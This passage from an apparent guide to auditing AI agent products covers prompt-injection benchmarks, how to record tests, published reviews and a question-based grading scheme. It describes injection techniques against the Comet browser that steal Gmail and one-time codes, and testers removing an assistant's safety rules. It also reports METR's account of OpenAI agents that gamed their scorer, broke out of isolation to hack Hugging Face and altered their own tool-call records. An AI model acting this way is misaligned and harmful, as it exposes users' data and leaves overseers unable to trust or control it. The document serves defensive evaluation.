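The attack success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% that Dziemian and colleagues found in 2026 are much lower than the earlier rates but not directly comparable, because the scenarios had changed and attackers now had to hide what they had done. In the later competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A reviewer who wants a ready-made set of attacks should therefore look for ones that have beaten strong models.

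Newer models have already made those figures out of date. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the success rate of prompt injection within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. The rates for three versions of GPT-5.6 were 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the 2026 competition, calls security evaluations a "continuously moving target" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

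A model's results in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. A buyer could therefore infer almost nothing from the coding result about an agent that clicks through web pages.

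Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that the attacker matters as much as the model. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 copies of an attacking model shared notes and had up to 320 attempts between them. When weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted the first 150 attempts in all or nearly all scenarios. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted the same attacker in only 1% of scenarios.

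These rates measure how often attackers triggered a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording a health reading for a user who had asked about tutoring, not how often they stole anything. Attacks might succeed less often if the request looked dangerous. The researchers kept Google's defences outside the model on only in a smaller test of an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. In that test, their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, and an existing public attack succeeded in 2.

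### What a test record must hold

Another tester should be able to repeat the test from the record alone. Here is one for the bank details example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Build 4.2 with its commit; model name returned by the provider; 21 October 2026 |
| Settings | Suspicious-mail filter on; model's reasoning mode on; default system prompt |
| Tester | Had the system prompt and a description of the filter; prepared all emails in advance |
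| Attempts | 60 different emails, one run each, a new session every time, one user request per session |
| Discarded runs | Three, because the model provider's service failed; all three repeated |
| Success criterion | For the attacker: the assistant gives the false account number without a warning |
| Result | 0 of 60; 95% upper bound 4.9% for emails of this kind |
| Trace | Full model input, tool calls, tool results and final answer for every run, including the clean ones |

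The discarded runs are there because a crashed session looks like a successful defence if nobody reads the trace.

A test report should define what counts as an attempt as well as give the number of attempts. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, people could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The number of turns also matters. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that models ranked differently when testers could continue a conversation than when they had only one message.

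The success criterion can change the result just as much. In the DeepMind tests, a model that called the right tool with the wrong details counted as having resisted the attack. That rule is fair for comparing models, but it would be wrong for C2, where loading any page outside the allowed domains disproves the claim, even if the address carried no stolen data. If no outside record shows whether an attack worked and the reviewer uses another model as the judge, they should read a sample of its verdicts. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges make mistakes and that attacks can fool them.

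The reviewer should also run ordinary jobs with the same settings. An assistant that warned about every invoice would pass the 60-email test, but its users would soon stop reading the warnings. Baek and colleagues recommend reporting a defence's effect on normal work as well as on attacks.

### When a result expires

A measured failure rate applies to one combination of model, tools, system prompt and permissions. A change to any of them voids it:

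- **A new model** can change the rate in either direction. A maker who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna to save money would have more than doubled the rate on the Gray Swan benchmark.
- **A new tool** adds its description to the model's input and may add a way in or out, so the reviewer has to update the diagram before retesting.
- **A new system prompt** can weaken a warning that depended on one sentence of the old one.
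- **A new permission** can make the same mistake more harmful, even if the model makes it no more often.

Test results stay valid for longer when a control is enforced in code. If the harness blocks pages outside the allowed domains, it will still block them after the maker changes the model, as long as the code and settings stay the same. Makers can also repeat boundary tests automatically at every release for almost no cost, which gives them a practical reason to move controls out of the prompt.

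A workable rule is to run the boundary tests at every release and repeat the failure-rate tests after any of the four changes, before customers get the new version. The adaptive test should follow any change of model or tools and run at least every three months, even if nothing has changed. The three-month limit is a judgement, but some limit is necessary because attackers improve even when the product does not change. In the DeepMind tests, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73% of scenarios when it was also the attacker, and in 34% when Argon was the attacker. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, also sets a schedule for testing.

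The provider may change the model without telling anyone. To catch this, the maker can send the assistant the same 20 hostile emails every week and order a full retest if the results shift. Twenty emails won't reveal a small change, but if the failure rate jumped from zero to 10%, each weekly run would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one failure.

A tester should rerun an attack more than once to check that a fault has been repaired. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. If an attack succeeds half the time, an ineffective repair would still pass a single rerun half the time, but would pass five in a row only about 3% of the time. The tester should then write new versions of the attack, because the maker may have blocked only the old wording.

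## What have published reviews done and found?

Published reviews of agent products range from short blog posts to long reports that list their own limitations. Readers can still compare them by asking the same questions about each: who commissioned it, which version and what access the reviewers had, what threat model they used, what evidence they collected, what they found, whether the maker fixed any problems, and how much of this an outsider can check.

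Four examples from 2025 and 2026 differ in almost every respect. Trail of Bits attacked Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, made by the search company Perplexity. 7ASecurity's *Lightweight Threat Model* (2026) covers Super Tanks, open-source software that checks agents' actions before they happen. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' writing, describes an attack on an unnamed consumer assistant. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated an incident rather than a product. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the records of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

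| | Comet | Super Tanks | Unnamed assistant | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Perplexity | The maintainers | Not named | OpenAI agreed to it |
| Version | Before launch, April 2025; no number | v3.2, commit c99a908 | Not given | Agent runs of 7 to 13 July 2026 |
| Access | The working browser | Documents and source code | The ordinary chat interface | Transcripts, messages and staff |
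| Threat model | Two trust zones and the tools between them | STRIDE, seven threats | Steps a capable attacker would take | Seven agreed questions instead |
| Evidence | Working attacks | Documents and some code | Attacks, described without records | The agents' own records |
| Fixes | Closed before launch, according to Perplexity | Recommended | None that a reader could confirm | Outside the scope |
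| What an outsider can check | Very little | The code at that commit | Nothing | The reasoning, but not the transcripts |

### Comet before launch

Comet's assistant works in a sidebar. It can read the page on screen, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would, including on sites where the user is logged in.

Trail of Bits divided the product into two main trust zones. One was the user's own machine, which holds browser profiles, browsing data and cookies (small files that can keep a user logged in). The other was Perplexity's servers, which run the chat and agent sessions. Data moves between the zones when the assistant uses its tools to fetch a web page, control the browser or search the history. The reviewers therefore treated each tool as a way an attacker might take private data from a logged-in site or act as the user.

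They then built working attacks along those routes. Every attack began with an ordinary request, in which the user asks the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controls. The pages used four kinds of injection:

- false instructions for summarising, which present extra steps as part of the job
- a false security check, which the assistant supposedly has to complete before continuing
- false system instructions, formatted to look as if they came from a trusted part of the system
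- a false user request, formatted to look as if the user had typed it

The reviewers describe five attacks that used these techniques alone or together. In all five, the assistant itself collected the user's Gmail messages and sent them to a server the attacker controlled, so the attacker did not need the user's password.

One of the attacks worked only because the reviewers had accidentally misspelled three words in a false system warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. If they had spelled the words correctly the first time, they might have recorded the attack as a failure and stopped testing it.

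The evidence that mail could leave the browser is strong, because the reviewers made it happen. But they give no success rates, so readers can't tell how often the attacks worked. They also don't describe Perplexity's repairs or report a retest. The only evidence for the repairs, which financial auditors would call inquiry, is a statement by Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, that the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

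The account ends with five recommendations for any company adding AI to a product: model the threats from the start, keep outside content separate from instructions, test regularly with a collection of prompt injections, give the agent as few permissions as possible, and apply the same controls to the agent's input as to any other untrusted input. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't show which ones Perplexity had adopted by the time it released Comet.

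### Comet after launch

On 25 July 2025, about three months after the audit, researchers at the browser company Brave reported another attack to Perplexity. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a user asking Comet to summarise a Reddit page where a stranger had left a comment with hidden instructions. The assistant found the user's email address, read a one-time login code in Gmail and posted both as a reply on Reddit. The stranger could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

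The attack started with the same kind of request as those in the audit and reached the same mailbox. But the attacker didn't need to control the page, since anyone can comment on Reddit, and the data left through a public reply on a well-known site. If Perplexity had fixed Comet only by blocking suspicious websites, the fix would not have stopped this attack.

Chaikin and Sahib attribute the flaw to Comet passing page text to the model without separating it from the user's instructions. Trail of Bits recommends that separation. Perplexity may have blocked the specific attacks from the audit without fixing the underlying weakness, or it may have fixed the weakness and a later change brought it back. Outsiders can't tell which without a description of the repairs.

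Perplexity released a first fix within two days, but Brave tested it the next day and found it incomplete. In a retest on 13 August, the attack no longer appeared to work. Brave published its findings a week later, then tested again and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with attacks of this kind, so a customer who relied on the 13 August result would have been misled.

In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image as text too faint for a person to notice. When a user took a screenshot and asked about it, the Comet browser read the text and acted on it. Chaikin and Sahib could only guess how Comet extracted the text because its code isn't public. Their timeline ends with publication on 21 October and lists no fix.

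The next day, researchers at Zenity reported an attack through a calendar invitation. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how an attacker could steal files from the computer of a user who asked Comet to accept a meeting. In one version, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data. Perplexity rated the flaw critical and added a rule in code that stops the agent from opening local files. On 13 February 2026, almost four months after reporting the flaw, Zenity confirmed that the rule worked. It announced the flaw publicly on 3 March (Zenity, 2026).

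A tester can check that repair by asking for a local file. But the research also covered a second attack, on accounts with the password manager 1Password. The Decoder reports that both companies released fixes, but that users had to turn some of them on and the default settings were still vulnerable.

These findings don't show that Trail of Bits did poor work. Its published attacks all start with a page summary and end with stolen mail, while the later attacks involve comments on other people's sites, screenshots, invitations and local files. The reviewers may have missed some of these routes, agreed to leave them out, or tested a version without the relevant features. Readers could have known which explanation was right if Trail of Bits had stated the exact version it tested and listed what it excluded.

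Perplexity has since published more about its defences. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports the company's claim that its BrowseSafe detector catches 91% of injections. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Polley, tests such defences on a much larger collection, which includes 32,187 pages built around injections found on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Attacks of this kind therefore no longer come only from researchers.

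The paper also helps explain why new flaws kept appearing. Its injections succeeded in only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged, but after an adaptive attacker revised them, they succeeded 79% of the time on average and up to 95%. The average covers several agents run in a sandbox with made-up private data, so it isn't a failure rate for Comet.

Chen and colleagues found that some models could identify an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while doing a task for the user. This is another problem with judging a product by its detection rate.

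### Super Tanks: a fixed version that nobody attacked

Super Tanks sits between agents and their tools. It filters what the agents read, checks each agent's identity and role, sends risky actions to an administrator for approval, and keeps a log. Its maintainers asked 7ASecurity to review it. Two senior auditors spent 1.35 person-days (about eleven hours) on the review in June 2026, including the write-up, and 7ASecurity announced the result in July.

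The auditors used a light version of STRIDE and related the threats to OWASP's Top 10 for agents. They rated seven threats by likelihood and impact and described the risk left after existing controls.

| Threat | Severity | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions change an agent's goal | High | Encoded or reworded instructions get past the filter |
| An agent misuses a tool or gets round the gateway that checks tool calls | High | A tool added later doesn't go through the gateway |
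| One agent impersonates another | Medium | Someone steals the key that proves agents' identities |
| Harmful code passes the quarantine for proposed changes | High | Approved code runs with all the privileges of the installation |
| Someone alters the files that define agents' roles | Medium | The attacker also alters the checksums meant to reveal the change |
| Someone tampers with logs or approval records | Medium | Approval records lack the protection that some other logs have |
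| Emergency controls fail | Medium | An action that began before a lockdown carries on |

The auditors based these findings on the documentation and source code, not on running the product. They describe their code review as limited and say they validated no exploits on a running system. In the order of evidence used for the mail assistant, their best-supported findings reach the fourth step, code, and none reach a record of operation or a repeated test.

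The auditors report that Super Tanks uses the key that proves agents' identities to derive the key that protects its log. Anyone who stole the identity key could therefore impersonate any agent and weaken the evidence of the impersonation. Reading the code is enough to establish this. But the "high" rating for hidden instructions is the auditors' judgement. They sent no hostile text through the filter, so the review doesn't show how often it would fail.

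The auditors also had no access to some of the tools and some of the software that starts the agents, which aren't part of the open-source release. They list this as a remaining uncertainty, which is important because the gateway protects only the tools that go through it. They also mention 1,398 automated tests "reported as passing", which suggests that they took the result from someone else.

Outsiders can check much of the rest. The scope gives the exact commit, so a programmer can open the same code and look for the shared key. The footnotes, however, link to the project's main branch, where files may have changed since the auditors read them.

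*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, a review from May 2025, examines Browser Use, an open-source agent, and names the two files in which it builds the model's input. The review finds no instruction there warning the model about prompt injections. It also notes that the agent puts the text of web pages at the end of the input, where, according to the review, models pay particular attention. Anyone can open the files and check the review's description of the code, but nobody outside Perplexity could do the same for Comet.

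The Super Tanks report calls the product's architecture "credible", a word its maintainers could use in advertising. But in 7ASecurity's announcement of the review, *Super Tanks lightweight threat model*, founder William Park says that an independent threat model "isn't a stamp of approval" and describes it as a map of where to look. The auditors recommend a more thorough review next, ideally with a full audit of the source code.

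### An assistant without a name

The Mondaq article reports that testers gained lasting control of the computer environment behind a consumer assistant, with full administrator rights, using only the chat window available to any customer. The assistant's safety rules were in ordinary text files that its account could edit. The testers removed the rules, and the assistant then helped them plan further attacks.

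The testers didn't carry out everything they planned. The assistant wrote a plan for further attacks on its own environment, and the testers stopped there because they counted its willingness to write the plan as the finding. They also had it write a message meant to take over another user's assistant. The article calls this a proof of concept, which is weaker evidence than showing that another user's assistant obeyed the message.

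The article gives no product name, version or test date, so outsiders can't check its account. Customers can't find out whether they use the assistant, the maker can't publicly dispute the account without identifying itself, and other researchers can't test whether the fault is still there. NVIDIA's testers also kept finding agents that could run any code and read secrets in plain text, which makes the story plausible but doesn't confirm it.

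The version on the law firm's own site, ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), was published on 16 July and updated on 28 August. It now describes patterns across several assessments rather than this one. It says a good report should preserve records such as prompts, tool calls, timestamps, logs and configuration changes. The original account would have been more convincing if it had included even a few of these for the unnamed assistant, with the identifying details removed.

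Reviewers often have good reasons for leaving names out. The client may have insisted on it, or the fault may not have been fixed yet. Intertek, a testing company, describes one client only as a professional services firm in Europe. But a company can also publish bad results about its own agent. Milliman, a consulting firm, reports that testers from DeepKeep attacked an agent Milliman had developed and could get around even a well-intentioned guardrail. Readers may not be able to try that agent, but they know which companies to ask about it.

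### What agents' own records add

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large test of its agents' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

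Hugging Face's own records would have shown an intrusion, but not why it happened. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. These showed that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

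According to METR, the agents could already produce the code that was supposed to prove success, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. Moving the answers somewhere safer therefore might not have stopped them.

The investigation also shows how much a review depends on who selects the records. At first, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample couldn't show how many agents saw the messages but didn't join the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, and METR expanded and revised its report. To see what was still missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent action behind each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered well over 95%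 of the agents' message board activity, apart from small gaps within individual transcripts.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered the record of at least one tool call, so that it showed a different command or result from the real one. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. It could at least compare the transcripts with the message board, which was a partly separate record.

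Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could have read them all in six days. METR had AI agents do much of the analysis and admits that they made mistakes, including one that caused them to miss a large amount of data. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

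Outside readers can't inspect the transcripts. OpenAI allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning and could remove any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR states that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so readers learn almost nothing about whether the behavior the report describes in detail could happen again.

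Still, the report is unusually easy to judge because readers know how METR obtained its records, what fraction is probably missing, where the analysis was unreliable and what METR had agreed not to examine. Neither the Comet account nor the Mondaq article offers comparable information.

### Which reviews get published?

The maker usually decides whether anyone outside the company sees a review it commissioned. Published reviews are therefore a selection, and nobody knows how many unpublished ones exist or what they found.

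Suppose a product has a serious flaw and each review independently has a 50% chance of missing it. If the maker commissions three reviews and publishes only the most favourable, there is an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5^3) that the published report will omit the flaw, even though everything in it may be true. Nothing suggests that Perplexity or the Super Tanks maintainers selected reviews this way, but readers cannot rule it out.

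Reviews that find serious faults can still be published. The Comet account describes serious failures, and Perplexity's security lead praised the work in it. But it came out in February 2026, ten months after the tests, and according to the account, the company closed the gaps. Waiting for repairs before publishing is normal practice and protects users, but it also means that the public mostly hears about faults the maker could fix. A review that found a fault too expensive to repair may never appear.

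Selection can also affect what goes into a published report. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Few reviewers admit to this pressure, although any who need companies to agree to future reviews must feel some of it.

Uncommissioned research has a different bias. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which was developing a competing browser agent, and Zenity sells security for agents. Both companies have reasons to publish successful attacks and little reason to report failed ones. Zenity Labs also describes refining its attack on test accounts it controlled until the attack worked reliably. Its result therefore shows what a patient attacker could achieve, but not how often a first attempt would succeed.

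Commissioned reviews probably make agent products look safer than they are, and uninvited ones may make them look less safe than they are. Counting either kind won't show what share of products is secure. If makers announced each review before it began, with the reviewer, version and scope, the public could at least see which reviews never had their results published. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

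Until makers do this, a reviewer can ask them directly. The mail assistant's maker should be able to list in writing every outside review from the past two years, the version each one tested, and why any report remains private. The reviewer can then compare the list with the maker's contracts and invoices.

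## How is a product graded by the questions it can answer in writing?

A reviewer can find some security gaps before sending any hostile emails, by asking the maker questions and seeing which ones it can answer in writing. A maker that can't say which credentials its mail assistant holds doesn't know what someone who stole them could do. If the maker can't explain how to stop the assistant in the middle of a job, the first customer whose assistant misbehaves will have to work out how to stop it without the maker's help.

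A written answer is weaker evidence than a missing one, because its writer may be mistaken about the product. The reviewer therefore calculates the written-answer rate when the answers arrive and the evidenced-answer rate after checking them.

### What writing adds to a conversation

Suppose an engineer says on a call that "anything going outside" needs the user's approval. A month later, nobody can be sure whether that included calendar invitations. If the maker instead writes, "In build 4.2 with default settings, the user must approve every email and every event with an outside guest," and an employee signs and dates it, the actions and version covered are clear. Someone at the company is also accountable for the statement, and one unapproved invitation to an outside guest would disprove it.

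A written answer can cost a company millions of dollars. In January 2021, the American defence contractor MORSECORP told the Department of Defense that it scored 104 for its implementation of a set of NIST security controls, on a scale from -203 to 110. According to the US Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that it actually scored -142. MORSECORP didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The company admitted these facts as part of a $4.6 million settlement of fraud allegations.

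MORSECORP also admitted that for three years it did not have a consolidated written plan for each of the systems concerned, describing the system's boundaries and its connections to other systems. Anyone who asked for those plans would have found this gap without testing anything.

Insurers also search a customer's application documents for false statements after a large claim, according to the law firm Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. This gives a maker's lawyers a reason to keep its answers vague, so the reviewer should treat an answer too vague to be wrong as no answer.

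### Questionnaires that already exist

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks seven yes-or-no questions about an agent, covering subjects such as credentials, logging and human oversight. It relates the answers to the risks of leaking sensitive data and taking actions the user didn't intend. Google offers the questions to start conversations and doesn't collect the answers, so answering "yes" doesn't commit anyone to anything.

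The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) has a section where companies justify their answers and give evidence. It goes with the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security measures for AI systems. A company can use the questionnaire to assess itself or a supplier, and it can publish its answers in the Alliance's registry without an outside audit.

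Many of the controls in the matrix concern how a company runs itself. One sample question is whether the company reviews its audit policies every year, and it could answer that correctly without looking at the agent's settings. The matrix also has a control on security boundaries for agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that the company has documented each agent's role, permitted actions and accessible interfaces.

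Goli proposes five questions for a company's own security team: who the agent is, what it may do right now, why a specific action was allowed, what the agent read before acting, and whether the company can stop it and reconstruct what happened. Goli also lists the evidence each question should produce. For the first question, this includes a named owner, a record of who approved the agent and a list of its credentials. For the last, it includes a tested procedure for halting the agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling queued actions.

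These come closest to what a reviewer of an agent product needs, but each is too broad to score as one item. For example, a company might be able to stop its agent within a minute but not know what the agent did.

None of the three produces a grade. *Valid-AI-ted* (Reavis, 2025) describes the nearest published scheme, an automated check of answers to the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaires. An AI model scores the answers for completeness and quality, and a company that passes gets a badge. The check meets a need, since the Alliance admits that the quality of self-assessments varies widely and that customers have to interpret them. But the model scores only the text of the answers, and nobody compares them with the product. Reavis, the Alliance's chief executive, hopes that the check will eventually draw on live settings and logs.

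No published standard seems to grade agent products by both their written answers and the evidence for them, so the scheme below is an illustration based on these precedents and on Cyber Essentials, a two-level British certification. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), the basic level is a verified self-assessment, and the "Plus" level adds independent technical testing of the same five areas. The UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to June 2025.

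### From a threat to a question

The reviewer starts with a row of the threat table, such as the stranger's email that makes the assistant create an event that contains private text and invites an outside guest. The maker's control for this threat is user approval, and claim C1 is that the assistant sends no mail without it. To know that C1 is true, the maker would need a complete list of the actions that run without approval, so the reviewer asks, "Which actions can the assistant take without the user's approval?"

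The maker can't answer that question with a plain "yes". As with a claim, the reviewer writes down beforehand what would prove the answer false. In this case, it would be any action that runs without an approval screen and isn't on the maker's list.

When a threat has no control, the reviewer asks a direct question about it. For a summary that leaves out an urgent message, the question might be "How would a user find out that a message was missing?"

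Published lists can provide a first draft of the questions. The *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, an online catalogue, turns 480 threats into questions, and its entries also describe a test and the evidence to keep. Its question about approval is "Can privileged actions execute without the required approvals?" This works well when engineers are discussing a diagram, but a maker filling in a form would write "no", and the reviewer would learn nothing from the answer.

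Google's question about guardrails has a similar problem. Google asks whether the agent has "policy guardrails" to prevent accidental or malicious misuse of the company's data and systems. The mail assistant's maker could truthfully say yes because the harness has a list of allowed domains, but the reviewer still wouldn't know which actions the guardrails cover or whether the model can ignore them.

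A checkable version of the question would be "In build 4.2 with default settings, which tool calls does the harness refuse, whatever the model requests?" The maker has to answer with a list, and the answer is wrong if any call on that list gets through in a boundary test.

Some questions need to be split because they ask about more than one thing. Google asks in one sentence whether the agent checks incoming requests for attacks and cleans its responses to prevent leaks. A maker whose agent only checks requests could answer yes or no in good faith.

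Here are twelve questions that would suit most agent products. Each refers to the reviewed build with its default settings.

| Subject | Question | What could confirm or contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | By which routes can text written by an outsider reach the model? | The captured model input after a test message by each route |
| Tools | Which tools can the model request? | Tool lists from the code and from the running product |
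| Identity | Which credentials does the agent hold, and with which scopes? | The connected services' own records |
| Memory | What keeps the text of an incoming email out of memory? | Harness code, and the memory store after a hostile email |
| Outgoing data | Which web addresses can the agent contact? | Boundary tests, including redirects |
| Approval | Which actions can the agent take without a person's approval? | Exported live settings, and an attempt at each action |
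| Approval | What can change in an action after the user has approved it? | Harness code, and an attempt to alter an approved message |
| Logging | Which parts of a tool call does the log leave out? | Comparison with records that the maker doesn't control |
| Staff access | Which of the maker's staff can read customers' mail, notes or logs? | The list of accounts and a month of access records |
| Shutdown | How long can the agent keep acting after an administrator stops it? | A timed drill with actions waiting in the queue |
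| Updates | Which changes reach customers without a new security test? | Release dates compared with test dates |
| Incidents | How soon does the maker notify an outsider whom its agent has harmed? | Records of an earlier incident or exercise |

A coding agent would need a question about its sandbox instead of the one about email and memory. The reviewer should settle the list before seeing any answers, since it would be easy to drop a question that got an awkward reply.

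### Five verdicts

The mail assistant's maker receives 20 questions: the twelve above and eight more specific ones. The reviewer gives each a verdict.

| Verdict | When the reviewer uses it | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by product evidence | The answer is specific, and evidence from the reviewed version supports it | 9 |
| Stated only | The answer is specific, but only the maker's word supports it | 5 |
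| Contradicted | Evidence from the reviewed version shows that the answer is false | 1 |
| Unanswered | The maker gave no answer, or one too vague to be wrong | 3 |
| Not applicable | The product lacks the feature concerned, and the reviewer has recorded why | 2 |

The two questions that don't apply are about running code and exchanging messages with other agents, which the mail assistant can't do. The *Atlas* advises keeping the reason for each verdict that a question doesn't apply, because a later change to the product may make the threat relevant. For example, if the maker added a tool for running spreadsheet macros, the question about running code would apply.

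When asked how long the assistant can keep acting after someone stops it, the maker wrote that "administrators can disable the assistant at any time". The question counts as unanswered because the maker didn't say whether an email already in the queue would still go out. The maker left two other questions blank: how a user would notice a message missing from the summary, and what limits the number of approval requests that one sender can trigger.

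The answer about staff access is stated-only because the maker never sent the list of accounts for its support console. The maker also promised to notify affected outsiders within 72 hours, but it has no past incident or exercise to show that it would.

The answer about logging is confirmed, even though claim C4 was false. After the reviewer found that the log cuts off long arguments, the maker described this limit in its written answer, which is now accurate. The log is still incomplete, and the reviewer reports that as a finding. A confirmed answer shows that the maker understands its product, which may still be insecure.

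The contradicted answer is about which actions need approval. The employee who filled in the form worked from company policy and included invitations, but the reviewer's test invitation had already shown that they don't need approval. The maker can correct the answer later, but the report should print the original beside the correction. Otherwise a maker could guess, wait for the reviewer to find the mistakes, and finish with a perfect form.

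### The mail assistant's grade

Two of the 20 questions do not apply, which leaves 18. The maker gave specific answers to 15 of them, including the one it got wrong, so the written-answer rate is 15/18, or 83%. The reviewer confirmed nine answers, so the evidenced-answer rate is 9/18, or 50%.

Both rates use the same denominator. Dividing the nine confirmed answers by the 15 written ones would give 60%, but a maker could then raise that rate by leaving difficult questions blank.

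For customers who want a single grade, the reviewer could use thresholds like these:

| Grade | Written-answer rate | Evidenced-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least 90% | At least 80% |
| B | At least 75% | At least 50% |
| C | At least 50% | At least 25% |
| D | Anything lower | Anything lower |

The reviewer sets the thresholds by judgement and should publish them before the review starts. The mail assistant would get a B based on the percentages alone.

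It shouldn't get one, because the contradicted answer concerns a threat that the reviewer ranked high. A stranger could use an invitation to take private mail out of the inbox, and the nine confirmed answers wouldn't make that any harder. The invitation would still go out even if the reviewer had confirmed all 17 other answers, for an evidenced-answer rate of 94%.

The maker also scored higher by giving a false answer. Its written-answer rate was 83%, but would have been 14/18, or 78%, if it had left the question about approval blank. Its evidenced-answer rate would have been the same either way. Without a penalty for false answers, a maker that doesn't know the answer does better by guessing.

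The reviewer therefore marks a question as critical if it concerns a high-ranked threat, and grades a product no higher than D while any critical answer is contradicted. The mail assistant has four critical questions: what keeps email out of memory, which web addresses the assistant can contact, which actions need no approval, and what can change after approval. The reviewer confirmed three of those answers and contradicted one, so the grade is D. If the maker restores the missing entry and the new build passes a retest, the evidenced-answer rate will rise to 10/18 (56%) and the grade to B.

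Even with the cap, a product can get a B while an attacker still has a way in. If the maker had truthfully written that invitations need no approval, the reviewer would have confirmed the answer and given the product a B, despite the same vulnerability. The truthful answer would help customers, who could switch off the calendar tool, but the reviewer should also print any unrepaired high-ranked finding next to the grade.

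### The final report

The first page gives the result in a few lines. The grade is capped at D because one critical answer was contradicted. Of the 18 questions, 15 were answered, and nine of those answers were confirmed. One high-ranked finding, on calendar invitations, is open. The rest has five parts.

1. **Scope.** This part gives the version, settings and exclusions that the reviewer recorded at the start, the access the reviewer had, and who paid for the review.
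2. **Threat model.** The reviewer includes the diagram and the threat table, with the reasons for each rank, so that a law firm can move the missing message higher up the list.
3. **Question table.** Each row has the question, the maker's full answer with its author and date, the verdict, and the number of the evidence behind it. For the approval question, the evidence is the exported settings (E12) and the record of the test invitation.
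4. **Findings.** The reviewer describes each fault in order of rank, with the steps to reproduce it, the maker's response, and the result of any retest.
5. **Untested matters.** This part lists what the reviewer couldn't or didn't check. For the mail assistant, that includes what the tool server's operator does with the queries it receives.

Makers may want to publish only the first page, so customers should ask for the question table as well. Two products with the same rates can be very different if one maker left the shutdown question blank and the other left out a minor detail about its software packages.

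### How the counts can mislead

A language model could write 20 confident answers in a minute, which makes the written-answer rate easy to inflate. The Alliance's automated check has the same weakness. IT Brief New Zealand reports that companies receive their scores privately and can use the tool's feedback to revise their entries. Reavis says members can resubmit as often as they like, while others get ten attempts. Some companies will use the feedback to improve their security, but others may only improve their wording, and a reader of the badge can't tell the difference.

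Generated answers do less well on the evidenced-answer rate. If a model writes the answers without access to the mail assistant's settings, any specific answer about what the assistant's token permits would be a guess that the reviewer could disprove in minutes. A vague answer would count as unanswered. A bluffing maker would therefore do best to be specific about matters that the reviewer can't check, such as what managers would do in a crisis. That would produce a high written-answer rate and a much lower evidenced-answer rate.

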